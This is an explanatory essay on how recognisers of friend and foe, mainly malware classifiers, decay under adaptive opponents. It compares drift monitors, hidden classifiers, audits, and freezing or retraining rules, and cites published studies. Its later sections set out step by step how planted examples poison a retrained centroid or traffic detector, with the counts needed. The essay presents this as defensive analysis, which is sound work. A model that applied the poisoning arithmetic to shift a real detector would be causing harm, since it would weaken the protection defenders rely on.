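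Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *McNdroid*, recorded three kinds of signal for 858,859 programs over the same years: the contents of the program file, its behaviour in a sandbox, and the pattern in which its functions call one another. Classifiers trained on file contents from 2013 had F1 scores of about 0.9 on programs from 2014, but averaged 0.28 to 0.36 on programs from 2018 to 2025. Combining the signals raised one classifier's average for 2018 to 2025 from 0.36 to 0.48, which helps but doesn't eliminate the decay.

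The two studies share several researchers and the same source of programs, so they do not independently confirm each other. A third, *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro, 2025), had more mixed results. It tested ten classifiers that were retrained every month on up to 400 newly labelled programs. On the main collection, every classifier still performed worse over the 30 months to December 2024. The decline was mild on a second collection and absent on two others. Kan and colleagues likewise found less drift in Windows programs and PDF files than in Android programs.

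A defender therefore can't use somebody else's data to estimate how fast a recogniser will decay. Even a forecast from the defender's own archive is probably too optimistic, because the foes in it were recorded before the recogniser existed and so were not trying to get past it.

### Four kinds of monitor

After deployment, the defender can measure decay directly only if someone establishes which arrivals were really foes, which is slow. *Learn to Adapt* (Kuppa and Le-Khac, 2022) estimates that labelling even 0.01% of a stream of over a million web samples a day would take analysts eight hours of continuous work. Most monitors therefore rely on indirect signs.

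| Monitor | What it needs | When it can warn | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sample test | Training signals and a batch of recent ones | When the batch is full | Changes in a small share of arrivals, or in what a signal means |
| Distance from prototypes | A typical point for each class | At each arrival | Foes that resemble friends |
| Falling confidence | The recogniser's own scores | After enough doubtful cases | Confident errors |
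| Measured error | True labels | When the labels arrive | Foes that nobody has unmasked |

A two-sample test compares recent signals with those in the training data. One standard measure, the maximum mean discrepancy, relies on a function k that is large when two readings are alike. For training readings x and recent readings y,

MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

If nothing has changed, readings are as similar across the two batches as within them, and the result is close to zero. To decide whether a result is too large to be due to chance, a program shuffles the readings between the batches many times and counts how often the shuffled batches give a result at least as large.

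Such a test needs no labels, but it reacts to every change, harmful or not. Sethi and Kantardzic point out that the false alarms use up experts' time and lead users to distrust the monitor. Friends may cause most of these alarms, since Kamol and colleagues found that the signals of harmless programs moved further from their 2013 values than those of malware, especially in the pattern of function calls.

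A recogniser can judge arrivals one at a time by their distance from prototypes, which are points that each represent a class. Kuppa and Le-Khac train a network to turn each arrival's signals into a short list of numbers, so that members of the same class lie close together. An arrival far from every prototype counts as drifted. CADE, an earlier system, similarly uses the distance to the nearest class centre, scaled by the usual spread of that class.

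But errors can also occur near a centre. On their main collection, Herzog and colleagues found that CADE's errors were concentrated at distances typical of the training examples, where its confidence was high. They studied natural drift, so nobody was trying to move toward a centre. Kuppa and Le-Khac also compare whole groups of arrivals with the training data, and report that their detector withstands attackers. They tested it against an attacker who knows the signals and the distribution of the data but not the defence. A designer would want a test against an attacker who knows the defence and adapts to it.

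A confidence monitor counts the cases near the threshold, or those on which several versions of the recogniser disagree. It takes almost no resources to run. Its warnings are useful only if errors get low confidence, and Herzog and colleagues found that they often did not. The classifier with the highest F1 score never had the most reliable ranking of doubtful cases. When classifiers were allowed to set aside their least confident decisions for review, most had a lower F1 score on the remaining decisions than they had before.

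The remaining check, measured error, is the most direct but the slowest to give a result. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* notes that monitors that track error are the most common type, but are of limited use against malware because labels arrive with significant delay. Pendlebury and colleagues cite a finding that antivirus verdicts take about a year to settle.

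The labels can also be wrong in the mimic's favour. Both Haque's and Kamol's teams counted a program as harmless if no antivirus scanner had flagged it. They would therefore have labelled malware as harmless if its makers had rewritten it until no scanner flagged it, so the true decay may be worse than the tables show.

### Why a good mimic is quiet

All of these monitors except measured error are designed to detect arrivals that look strange or doubtful, and a successful mimic looks neither. As its copy improves, its friendly score rises and its distance from the friendly prototype falls, so each indirect monitor shows normal or improving conditions.

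In the invented example of 10,000 arrivals, the mimics leave little trace in the daily figures. The recogniser turned away 292 arrivals before 100 of the foes became mimics, and 205 afterwards. This 30% fall in refusals is the clearest sign of the change, and most managers would welcome it.

A two-sample test on the accepted arrivals does no better. The 90 successful mimics make up about 0.9% of those accepted. If the total variation distance between their signals and those of accepted friends is 0.1, they can change the share of arrivals with any given reading by at most about 0.09 percentage points. For a reading that half of all friends give, chance alone typically changes that share by about 0.7 points between two batches of this size.

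### A hidden second classifier

A defender can try to design the recogniser so that a mimic causes a detectable change. Sethi and Kantardzic propose dividing the signals between two classifiers. They rank the signals by how well each separates friends from foes, then assign them to the classifiers in turn so that both get useful ones. The first classifier makes all the decisions. The second judges the same arrivals, but the defender keeps its verdicts secret.

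An attacker who probes the system can find out what satisfies the first classifier but gets no feedback about the second. Its mimics will therefore tend to pass one and fail the other. The monitor keeps a running average D of how often the two disagree:

new D = λ × old D + (1 − λ) × (1 if they disagree on this arrival, otherwise 0)

With λ = 499/500, the average covers roughly the last 500 arrivals. If D moves more than three standard deviations from its normal level, experts label the next 500 arrivals. The system retrains only if those labels confirm that accuracy has fallen. (Whether retraining is wise is a separate decision with risks of its own.)

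Sethi and Kantardzic tested this on four collections with simulated attacks. Each stream had 20,000 arrivals, half of them foes. The attacker began probing after 1,000 arrivals and attacked after 10,000. It also trained its own classifiers on the answers to its probes and dropped any disguise on which they disagreed, leaving only confident copies. The table gives accuracy over the whole stream, averaged over ten runs.

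| Collection | No monitor | Confidence monitor | Hidden classifier | Every label known at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data | 74.2% | 74.2% | 93.7% | 95.7% |
| Mouse movements of people and bots | 74.3% | 73.9% | 96.5% | 97.7% |
| Phishing and genuine web pages | 68.9% | 68.5% | 91.3% | 93.8% |
| Handwritten 0s and 8s | 71.9% | 71.7% | 92.9% | 95.6% |

The confidence monitor missed the attack in all four collections. The hidden classifier detected it every time, and experts had to label only 2.5% of the stream. Over five successive attacks, it needed 5% of the labels, and its accuracy averaged about two percentage points below that of a system given every label. The gap was largest on the synthetic data, at 4.3 points.

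In these results, the system redivided the signals each time it retrained, which exposes some previously hidden signals to the next round of probing. Keeping the original division avoids this exposure, but it lowered accuracy by up to 8 points in the single-attack test on the synthetic data and by much less elsewhere.

Holding back signals also makes a recogniser perform worse in ordinary use. Sethi and Kantardzic split the signals in each of five security datasets in half, then compared a classifier using the weaker half with one using all the signals. The loss ranged from 0.1 points for mouse movements to 4.2 points for phishing pages.

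The idea works against an opponent who learns by probing. It can fail against one who learns by watching friends, because a replayed radio recording carries the hidden signals along with the exposed ones, and both classifiers will accept it. The simulated attacker also didn't know about the hidden classifier, and foes made up half of the stream. If mimics were only 1% of arrivals, they could raise the disagreement rate by at most one percentage point. If the two classifiers normally disagreed on 5% of arrivals (an invented figure), chance alone would move a plain average over 500 arrivals by about one point.

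Disagreement can also grow without any attack on the system. Kamol and colleagues trained one classifier on each of their three kinds of signal and measured the classifiers' agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Kappa fell from 0.77 in 2014 to below zero in 2024, although nobody had attacked the classifiers. An alarm based on disagreement would have gone off long before 2024, and experts would have had to work out why.

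### Audits of accepted arrivals

A good mimic looks right on every signal the recogniser measures, so the defender needs checks that use other evidence. The most general is an audit, in which the defender picks accepted arrivals at random and identifies them by a method too slow or expensive to use on every arrival, such as inspecting an aircraft after it lands or having an analyst read a program's code.

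Suppose that a fraction m of accepted arrivals are mimics, and that an audit unmasks a mimic with probability s. By the same arithmetic as for a test in which no mimic gets in, the number of random audits that gives a 95% chance of finding at least one is

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − ms) ≈ 3 / (ms)

| Mimics among accepted arrivals | Audits needed if each one is reliable | Audits needed if each unmasks half the mimics |
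|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 59 |
| 5% | 59 | 119 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |

In the invented example, about 1 accepted arrival in 105 is a foe, so the defender needs roughly 315 reliable audits to be confident of finding one. At ten a day, that takes about a month. Finding one foe also isn't enough to estimate how many there are. Even if 300 audits turn up three, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 2.9%.

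The arrivals must be chosen at random, because inspectors who follow their instincts will pick the odd-looking ones and miss the good mimics. A defender with a hidden classifier can still spend part of the budget on cases where it disagrees with the deployed one. Sethi and Kantardzic tested this on synthetic data in which 5% of arrivals were foes and experts could label 25 of every 500. Foes made up 4% of the labelled cases with random selection, and 48% when up to half of the budget went to disagreements. Some random selection is still needed to get an unbiased estimate of the rate and to find mimics that get past both classifiers. Audited cases often become training data later, which gives an opponent a reason to plant some.

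### Rosters, conduct and repetition

Counting takes less work than auditing. If 40 friendly aircraft took off and the recogniser has accepted 41 on their return, either at least one is a foe or the roster is wrong. The quality of the disguise does not affect the count. On a network, the equivalent sign is a registered device that appears in two places at once.

But a count doesn't show which arrival is the extra one, and it fails if a mimic replaces a friend that did not come back. It also depends on good records. If one friendly flight in fifty goes unrecorded, a day with 500 flights will have about ten unexplained arrivals even with no foes. Rosters are therefore most useful where friends are few and somebody already keeps track of them, as at a military airfield, and less useful for software, since nobody has a list of all honest programs.

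A mimic finds it harder to keep behaving like a friend after it has been accepted, because at some point it has to act on its hostile purpose. For example, an accepted program begins to encrypt its owner's files, or an accepted aircraft leaves its corridor and turns toward a target. This behaviour may appear too late to prevent the harm, but it can expose others that used the same disguise. Trying to observe it in advance is less dependable. Kamol and colleagues note that malware can evade sandboxes and that a trial run may exercise only a little of a program's code.

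Mimics may also resemble one another too closely. Friends vary, but an opponent who has made one good disguise wants to reuse it. As an invented example, suppose two randomly chosen friends match to within the sensor's precision once in 10,000 comparisons. One hundred friendly arrivals form 4,950 pairs, so the defender would expect about half a match on average. If ten of the arrivals are instead replays of one recording, those ten alone produce 45 matches.

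Each of those ten might pass every other test and be exposed only by comparison with the others. But friends can be uniform too, as when thousands of people install the same version of a program, so the defender has to know how much variation is normal for each type of friend. An opponent who expects the check can easily add variation. Sethi and Kantardzic's simulated attacker already added it by blending several successful probes and altering the result slightly each time.

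## Freezing the rule or retraining it

When a recogniser starts to lose accuracy, the defender can freeze the rule or retrain it on recent data. A frozen rule gradually gets worse as the foes adapt. Retraining can keep the rule up to date, but the foes help produce the data it learns from.

### Arguments for each choice

Developers can test a frozen rule for months, with adaptive attacks and thousands of trials, and the results will still describe how the deployed rule responds to those attacks a year later. A robustness certificate applies only to the exact weights in the proof. Retraining changes the weights, so the developers would have to repeat both the tests and the proof. A frozen rule also needs no new labels, and nothing that an opponent sends after deployment can change it.

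But an opponent can study a frozen rule at leisure. Lowd and Meek's attack on spam filters took a median of about 9,000 queries in the easiest case. An attacker who sends 25 probes a day, few enough to escape notice, gets through 9,000 in a year. If the defender retrains every quarter, the attacker has only about 2,300 queries before some of what it has learned goes out of date. (Only some, because a retrained rule usually resembles the previous one.)

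The main argument for retraining is that frozen rules can become much less accurate over time. The classifier that Haque and colleagues tested was accepting half the malware within three years of the end of its training data. Retraining lets the rule learn from new foes if someone has identified them.

### Four hundred retraining experiments

*Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues, 2026) compared never retraining, retraining at regular intervals, and retraining only when a monitor detects drift. The experiments used 23,190 malicious Android programs from five families.

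1. Pick two families. The classifier has to tell them apart.
2. Sort the first family's programs by date into batches of 50. In each batch, use the first 30 for training and the other 20 for testing. The second family supplies the same 30 training programs and 20 test programs throughout.
3. Under the static policy, train once on the first batch and test on every batch. Under the periodic policy, train a new model for every batch. Under the drift-triggered policy, keep the current model until the monitor raises an alarm.

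The researchers tested four kinds of classifier on 20 ordered pairs of families, which makes 80 combinations. They ran each combination once with the static policy, once with the periodic policy and once with each of three monitors, for a total of 400 experiments. These are the averages for the neural network, with typical settings for the monitors.

| When the model was retrained | Accuracy | Retrainings avoided |
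|---|---|---|
| Never | 82.5% | All |
| Every batch | 96.7% | None |
| When the share of outliers changed | 94.9% | About 65% |
| When the programs clustered differently | 94.8% | About 58% |
| When a two-sample test found a difference | 93.8% | About 69% |

Periodic retraining produced about 92 models per family on average. The most accurate monitor came within two percentage points of that policy's accuracy with roughly a third as many models. The other kinds of classifier also gained from retraining. Even the worst of the four averaged 93.3% with retraining, compared with 84.2% for the best without it.

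The gap between the static model and the periodically retrained ones is probably larger than it would be in practice. The static model learned from only 60 programs, far fewer than a real frozen rule would. The researchers also tried 100 settings for each model and kept the one that scored best on the test programs in that model's batch. They say they had too little data for a separate validation set, and that this method gives an upper bound on performance. The method favours the periodic models because each was scored on the same programs used to tune it, while the static model was tuned on the first batch and scored on every batch.

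The experiments also assume that correct labels are available for the first 30 programs in a batch before the other 20 arrive. The dates are approximate, since the earliest is January 2005, more than three years before the first Android phone went on sale.

For friend-or-foe recognition, the study's larger limitation is that its data contained no harmless programs and no opponent who responded to the classifier. It therefore supports only the conclusion that, when drift is visible in the signals, retraining only when a drift alarm goes off can achieve most of the benefit of constant retraining. A good mimic may never set off the alarm, and the rule would then stay frozen.

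### Old foes that pass again

Retraining can also make a detector miss malware that its previous version caught. Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues (2025) call this security regression in *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection*. They found that updates caused it in up to 3–6% of previously detected malware.

Average scores can hide the problem, because

fall in detection rate = share newly missed − share newly caught

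Suppose an old version catches 900 of 1,000 malicious programs and the new version catches 910. The new version may catch 50 programs that the old one missed and miss 40 that the old one caught. An attacker who has kept its old programs can, with almost no effort, send them all again after each update and see which ones now pass.

Ghiani and colleagues updated detectors every three months on two collections of Android programs and tested each updated version on past and current programs. The table gives results for a neural network. "Newly missed" is the average share of all malicious test programs that the previous version caught but the updated one missed.

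| How the detector was updated | Newly missed, 2017–2019 | Detected, 2017–2019 | Newly missed, 2014–2018 | Detected, 2014–2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On new data only | 3.17% | 84.0% | 2.92% | 84.9% |
| On new data, with a penalty for changed verdicts | 1.05% | 83.7% | 1.75% | 81.3% |
| On new and all earlier data | 1.16% | 87.1% | 0.54% | 92.3% |

The penalty in the middle row is the researchers' remedy. During training, the program adds this amount to the loss:

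λ × Σ wᵢ × ½ × (new output − old output)²

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty, and the sum is over the training examples. The weight wᵢ is 1.5 where the old version was right and 1 where it was wrong. The penalty roughly halved the number of newly missed programs across the methods the team tried. For one linear classifier, it cut the share from 6.44% to 1.87%. But it also keeps the new version close to the old one even where the old one was wrong, which may be why the detection rate fell. This is a serious drawback against mimics, because retraining should correct the old version's mistake of accepting a mimic.

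Training on all the data gave the highest detection rate in both collections without any penalty. Antivirus companies can't easily do this, since the AV-TEST Institute records about 450,000 new malicious programs a day. A defender who recognises aircraft or radio transmitters has far fewer examples and can usually keep them all for training.

### Retraining with few labels

Someone also has to label the new data. *SEED* (Amalapuram, Shresta and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that an analyst can review about 80 programs a day. At that rate, labelling all 450,000 programs in one day would take more than 5,600 analysts.

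Their method starts from several months of data in which only 20% of the programs have labels. It matches each unlabelled program with the most similar labelled one and trains the network to treat the two alike. In later months, analysts label a small number of programs that the method selects. The researchers compared the method with HCL, a leading earlier method, by area under time. This metric is the average of a score over time, in this case the area under the precision–recall curve, which ranges from 0 to 1.

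| Collection | HCL, all labels | HCL, some labels | SEED, some labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| BODMAS, 7 test months | 0.795 | 0.613 | 0.810 |
| AndroZoo, 24 test months | 0.879 | 0.780 | 0.855 |

SEED with a fifth of the early labels did slightly better than HCL with full labels on one collection and slightly worse on another. On a third, it did only about as well as HCL with the same partial labels.

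The choice of programs to label also mattered. Amalapuram and colleagues first sent analysts the programs that looked least like known examples. Most of these turned out to be harmless, and training on them biased the classifier and made it worse. Selecting programs close to the known harmless and malicious groups worked better. This might also help against mimics, which lie close to the harmless group, but nobody has tested it. The researchers assume the attacker knows neither the data nor the algorithm.

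The matching step saves labels by relying on resemblance, which could be a weakness against a better-informed attacker who copies the friendly signals. The labelled program most similar to an unlabelled mimic is likely to be a friend, and training would then teach the network to treat the mimic as a friend too.

### When retraining settles

In the experiments so far, the foes changed independently of the rule. When they respond to each new rule, every retraining can prompt another change, and the process may or may not settle. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) developed a theory of this process in *Performative Prediction*. They call a prediction performative if it changes the outcome it predicts, as when drivers take another road because of a traffic forecast.

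Let θ stand for the weights of a rule and D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from deploying it. Retraining on the latest data then means

next θ = the rule with the lowest average loss on data from D(current θ)

A rule is performatively stable if retraining returns the same rule. Such a rule may not exist. In one of the paper's examples, adapted here to air defence, a defender forecasts the share θ of raids that will come through a northern corridor. The enemy learns the forecast and sends every raid south if θ is at least ½, and north otherwise. If the forecast is 1, all the raids go south, so retraining changes it to 0. Then all the raids go north, and retraining changes it back to 1. The forecast alternates forever, although a constant forecast of ½ would give a much smaller squared error.

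Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles on a single stable rule if

ε < γ / β

- ε, the sensitivity, limits how far the data can move for each unit of change in the rule. They measure the movement by the earth mover's distance, which is the least amount of shifting needed to turn one distribution into the other.
- γ measures how sharply the loss rises as the rule moves away from the best one. It must be greater than zero, a property called strong convexity.
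- β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change when the rule or the data change.

Roughly, the population must react mildly to changes in the rule, and the data must clearly favour one rule over its neighbours. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the speed:

distance from the stable rule after t retrainings ≤ (εβ/γ)ᵗ × distance at the start

In an invented example with ε = 0.2, β = 2 and γ = 1, the factor is 0.4, and five retrainings remove about 99% of the distance. If any of the conditions fails, retraining never settles in some cases.

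Friend-or-foe recognition often doesn't meet the theorem's conditions. The loss of a neural network is generally not convex in its weights, so the theorem doesn't apply to most modern recognisers. Foes may also respond abruptly, since a foe that mimics only when it benefits can switch once the threshold passes a certain point. A defender can't easily measure ε, the sensitivity of the data to changes in the rule, without deploying several rules and watching how the enemy reacts to each. The theory also assumes that the same rule always produces the same data, but an opponent that has learned to copy a signal still has that skill when the defender brings back an older rule.

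A newer result avoids most of these conditions by using a random mixture of rules instead of a single rule. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) studies no-regret learning methods, whose average loss over time becomes no worse than that of the best fixed rule on the same data. If the defender keeps every version that such a method produces and picks one at random for each decision, the mixture approaches stability however the population reacts. For convex losses, the remaining gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√T over T versions, so halving the gap takes four times as many versions. The result also holds when the data depend on the whole history of deployed rules.

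In the corridor example, the defender can do this by retraining on all past raids instead of only the latest ones. Starting from 1, the forecasts are then 0, ½, ⅓, ½, ⅖ and so on, approaching ½. However, choosing among versions at random weakens security, because a foe that can try repeatedly will eventually meet the version that is easiest to fool.

### A stable rule can be a bad one

A stable rule is the best one for the data it produces, but another rule might produce easier data. Perdomo and colleagues show that the stable rule and the best rule are close together when the population reacts weakly and the loss doesn't depend too heavily on the data. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) shows how badly a stable rule can perform when those conditions don't hold. The example below is from that paper, with numbers filled in.

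Suppose the rule is a single number θ between −1 and 1, and deploying it produces data z = 0.75θ. The loss is −θz + ½θ², and lower is better. The best rule for any given z is θ = z, so each retraining multiplies θ by 0.75. Starting from 1, θ falls to 0.75, then 0.56, and continues toward 0. But a rule's loss on its own data is −0.25θ², which rises with each retraining, from −0.25 at the start to −0.14 after the first and eventually toward 0. The process therefore settles on the worst rule available, even though the condition for settling is met, since ε is 0.75, which is less than γ/β = 1.

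The earlier example of deterring mimics shows how the best rule can fail to be stable. In that example, a stricter threshold made mimicry no longer worthwhile, which cut accepted foes from 93 to 6 but raised refused friends from 98 to 490. Suppose that accepting one foe is as bad as refusing 10 friends.

| Invented example | Cost of refused friends | Cost of accepted foes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
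| Looser threshold, foes mimic | 98 | 930 | 1,028 |
| Stricter threshold, foes don't mimic | 490 | 60 | 550 |

The stricter threshold is clearly better, but the data collected under it contain no mimics, and both thresholds stop undisguised foes equally well. Retraining on those data will therefore loosen the threshold to refuse fewer friends, with an expected loss of 98 + 60 = 158. The mimics then return, and the actual loss is 1,028. The next retraining tightens the threshold again. Over time, the loss averages 789, compared with 550 for a defender who keeps the stricter threshold despite the apparently wasteful refusals.

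This is another argument for freezing at least the threshold. A strict threshold can deter mimics only while they expect it to stay strict.

### Why cuckoo hosts do not learn their chicks

Some birds face a version of the same choice. Many hosts of the common cuckoo learn what their own eggs look like and throw out eggs that differ, yet they feed cuckoo chicks that look nothing like their own. Lotem (1993) argued in *Learning to recognize nestlings is maladaptive for cuckoo Cuculus canorus hosts* that learning to recognise chicks would do these birds more harm than good.

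A cuckoo's egg lies among the host's own eggs, so a bird that learns from its first clutch sees plenty of genuine ones. But a cuckoo chick ends up alone in the nest, so a parent whose first brood is a cuckoo would learn to recognize the cuckoo as its own and reject its real chicks in every later brood.

A simplified calculation shows why the cost is so high. Let q be the chance that a cuckoo takes over a brood, and count a successful brood as 1. Suppose that a parent that recognises a cuckoo chick and abandons it recovers a fraction s of a brood, perhaps by nesting again. For each brood after the first,

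expected gain from learning = (1 − q) × q × s

expected loss from learning = q × (1 − q) × 1

Learning helps the host only if the first brood has no cuckoo and the later one does, and harms it only in the reverse case. The two cases are equally likely, so q cancels out. Learning is therefore worthwhile only if s is greater than 1, meaning that abandoning a cuckoo is worth more than raising a whole brood. By the time the chick is alone, the host's own brood is already lost, so s is very likely below 1.

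Lotem's argument also explains why hosts discriminate between chicks mostly when the parasite grows up alongside the host's young. American coots, for example, use the first chick to hatch as their standard. Other coots seldom lay in a nest before its owner has laid some eggs, so this chick is usually the owner's. When researchers arranged for the first chick to be another coot's, the owners discriminated against their own chicks.

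Grim, Kleven and Mikulica (2003), in *Nestling discrimination without recognition*, agree that learned recognition would do hosts of this kind more harm than good, but propose that birds may also have a defence that requires no learning. In field observations, reed warblers deserted about 15% of cuckoo chicks. A parent could, for instance, follow something much like a frozen rule and stop feeding any brood that needs care for unusually long, without knowing what a chick should look like.

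A recognition rule retrained only on newcomers it has accepted resembles a host bird that learns from whatever is in its nest. A few mimics are less likely to replace the template if the training data always include friends whose identity someone has verified independently. Unlike the bird, a defender can also discard a bad update and train again.

### Working out a decision

Whether to freeze the rule or retrain it depends on how fast a frozen rule decays, how likely an opponent is to corrupt an update, and how much harm a corrupted update would do. As an invented example, suppose a rule loses 2 percentage points of accuracy each month after training. If the defender freezes it for a year, the monthly losses rise from 0 to 22 points and average 11. If the defender retrains it every quarter, the losses are 0, 2 and 4 points in each quarter and average 2.

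Now suppose that an opponent corrupts each update with probability p, and that a corrupted update costs a further 30 points until the next one. The first quarter uses the original rule, so only three of the four quarters are at risk. The average loss with quarterly retraining is

2 + ¾ × 30 × p = 2 + 22.5p

With monthly retraining, the rule never has time to decay, but 11 of the 12 months are at risk, so the average loss is 27.5p. This is less than 11 when p is below 0.4.

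| Chance of corruption per update | Frozen for a year | Retrained quarterly | Retrained monthly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 11 | 4.3 | 2.8 |
| 0.4 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| 0.6 | 11 | 15.5 | 16.5 |

Both schedules break even when the chance of corruption per update is 0.4. Below that, retraining as often as possible is best in this example, provided that the chance stays the same however often the rule is updated. In practice, frequent updates leave less time to check each one. If more checking reduces the chance from 0.2 for a monthly update to 0.05 for a quarterly one, quarterly retraining loses 3.1 points on average and monthly retraining loses 5.5.

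The break-even point falls quickly under less favourable assumptions.

- If the rule loses only half a point a month, the break-even chance of corruption is 0.1.
- If a point lost to corruption does twice as much harm as a point lost to drift, it is 0.2. This is plausible, because an opponent who corrupts an update can choose which foes will benefit.
- If nobody notices the corruption and it lasts for the rest of the year, the break-even chance is about 0.23.

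Freezing the rule makes sense only for a limited time. If the decay continued at the same rate, a frozen rule would lose an average of 35 points in its second year, more than the 32 that quarterly retraining would lose even if the opponent corrupted every update. That time may be less than a year if the opponent can repaint its trucks, as in Ukraine. The hardest number to estimate is p, because it depends on the opponent's effort and on how well the defender protects the training data.

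### Combining frozen and updated parts

A defender can also freeze part of the system and retrain the rest. Antivirus products have long done something similar. Ghiani and colleagues describe how these products often combine a learned detector with signatures, fixed patterns that identify particular known programs. A signature still catches its program after every update to the detector, but it fails when the attacker modifies the program slightly, so the learned detector has to catch the variants. A list of known foes is an easy remedy for security regression in any recogniser that can reliably identify individual foes.

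A stronger version combines a frozen recogniser with an updated one and accepts a newcomer only if both accept it. The updated recogniser can learn to stop new mimics that the frozen one accepts. If an opponent corrupts the updated one, the system still can't accept any foe that the frozen one refuses. At worst, the corrupted recogniser lets through everything the frozen one accepts, or refuses friends, who will probably notice.

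A frozen core with an updated layer suits cases in which foes change quickly and friends don't, because the layer can't admit a friend that the core refuses. For example, the frozen classifier of Haque and colleagues, used as the core, would have refused few friends from 2018 to 2025. But if the updated layer had failed, the core would have let in nearly two-thirds of the malware.

Another option is to freeze most of a neural network and retrain only its last step, which needs fewer labeled examples because there are fewer weights to adjust. The frozen part turns each newcomer's signals into a shorter list of numbers, and the last step uses only that list. If the frozen part discards the one signal that distinguishes a new mimic from a friend, retraining the last step cannot recover it.

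Whatever the design, the defender can freeze the test that every update must pass. The test set would contain known foes, verified friends, and mimics made by several methods, and examples collected in service would be added only after an independent check. Before release, the developers compare the old and new versions' decisions on each example. If an update makes the rule accept 3% of the foes it used to reject, a test set with 1,000 such foes will show about 30 new errors, which are easy to notice even if the average score has improved. The developers can then reject the update. But the test set can reveal only the failures that its examples trigger, and an opponent who corrupts an update may have trained the rule to accept a pattern that none of them contains.

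## Protecting a retrained rule from planted examples

If the defender retrains on newcomers that the current rule has accepted, an opponent can corrupt the update by sending mimics, without needing access to the defender's computers. A mimic that gets in is labelled as a friend in the training data, so retraining shifts the rule slightly toward accepting newcomers like it. The opponent can then send a second mimic that looks slightly less like a friend than the first. This can continue until the rule accepts the opponent's real attack with no disguise.

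The planted examples need not be harmful themselves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a recogniser accepts aircraft flying within 20 km/h of the friendly average of 200 km/h, and that the enemy's bombers fly at 280 km/h. The enemy can send cheap unarmed drones at 219 km/h, then slightly faster ones as retraining raises the average. Once the average reaches 260 km/h, the rule accepts the bombers.

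### How far each planted example moves the rule

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, calculated how fast this attack works against a simple rule that many intrusion detectors use. The rule stores the average c of n examples, accepts anything within a radius r of it, and adds each accepted example to the average. They assume that the opponent knows the rule and its current average, since anyone who can watch the same traffic can estimate both.

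The most effective planted example x lies on the very edge of the accepted region, in the direction of the attack. If the rule makes room for it by dropping an old example of average value, then

new average = c + (x − c) / n

The distance from c to x is r, so the average moves by r/n. The edge of the accepted region moves with it, and the opponent can repeat the step. After i planted examples, the average has moved by i × r/n.

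If the rule keeps every example instead, each new one counts for less than the one before. The first moves the average by r/(n + 1), the second by r/(n + 2), and so on:

total movement = r × [1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + i)] ≈ r × ln(1 + i/n)

The table applies both formulas to a rule that starts with 1,000 examples. The bombers are 60 km/h, or three radii, outside the accepted range.

| How far the average has to move | Planted examples if old ones are dropped | Planted examples if all are kept |
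|---|---|---|
| 0.18 radii | 180 | about 197 |
| 1 radius | 1,000 | about 1,720 |
| 3 radii | 3,000 | about 19,100 |

Keeping every training example protects the rule well against foes far outside its boundary, but hardly at all against those just outside it. Such near foes may be common. Kloft and Laskov measured 20 types of web attack against a rule trained on real web requests, and all lay between 0.06 and 0.18 radii outside the boundary.

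It makes little difference which old example the rule drops. Dropping one at random gives the same speed on average. When the rule dropped the example most similar to the new one, to preserve variety, the average still moved at a steady rate in simulations, and the rate rose with the number of signals. When Kloft and Laskov attacked a rule of this kind with real web traffic, the opponent never had to send more than 35% as many examples as the original training set contained.

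### What a long memory costs

A rule that resists planted examples by keeping every example also adapts slowly when friendly aircraft change. Suppose new engines raise the average speed of friendly aircraft by 5 km/h, a quarter of a radius, so that the rule still accepts most of them. With a fixed memory of 1,000 examples, the rule's average completes 95% of this change after about 3,000 new arrivals. If the rule keeps every example, this takes 19,000 arrivals.

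These figures are almost the same as those for the three-radius attack because the same formula applies to both. A change that takes k × n new examples with a fixed memory takes (eᵏ − 1) × n when the rule keeps every example, whether an enemy or an engine manufacturer causes it. The average contains no information about who sent an example, so a longer memory slows the response to both kinds of change. The delay also grows with the archive, so a rule that has run for ten years will barely respond to this year's changes in friendly signals.

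### Honest examples pull the average back

So far the opponent has supplied every new example, which few opponents can do. Let ν be the opponent's share of the new examples, and let D be how far the average has moved, in radii. Each planted example pushes the average forward by 1/n of a radius. Each honest one, which on average still lies at the starting point, pulls it back by D/n. The two effects balance when

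ν × 1 = (1 − ν) × D, so D = ν / (1 − ν)

An opponent who supplies 5% of the examples can therefore move the average by about 0.05 radii, one who supplies half can move it by one radius, and one who supplies 75% can move it by three. The memory size n does not appear in the formula. A longer memory delays the attack but does not change how far the average eventually moves, so in the long run a defender gains more from reducing the opponent's share than from storing more data.

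The formula assumes that the rule keeps accepting honest examples as it moves. If it starts rejecting friends on the far side, they no longer pull it back and the attack speeds up. Kloft and Laskov's remedy is to monitor the false rejection rate and, if it passes a limit, to stop learning and reload an earlier version of the rule. With a low limit, the formula stays nearly correct. It predicted that the 20 web attacks would need between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic. The one attack they simulated in full had a predicted requirement of 15.2%. It failed with 14% of the traffic and succeeded with 16%.

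### A network monitor and a stored face

An attacker can shift more complicated rules in the same way. Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (*Antidote*, 2009) studied a monitor that learns the main patterns in a network's traffic and reports departures from them. An attacker who plans to flood one route first sends harmless extra traffic along it, so that the retrained monitor treats large swings there as normal. In their early experiments, the monitor missed 4% of attacks when its training data were clean. Extra traffic averaging 4% on the affected links doubled that rate, and 10% raised it to 24%.

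The attacker could also spread the extra traffic over several retrainings. An increase of only 5% per week gave the attacker a 50% chance of evading the monitor after three weeks. A check that compares each week with the previous one would catch this only if it flagged 5% growth, but legitimate traffic often grows too.

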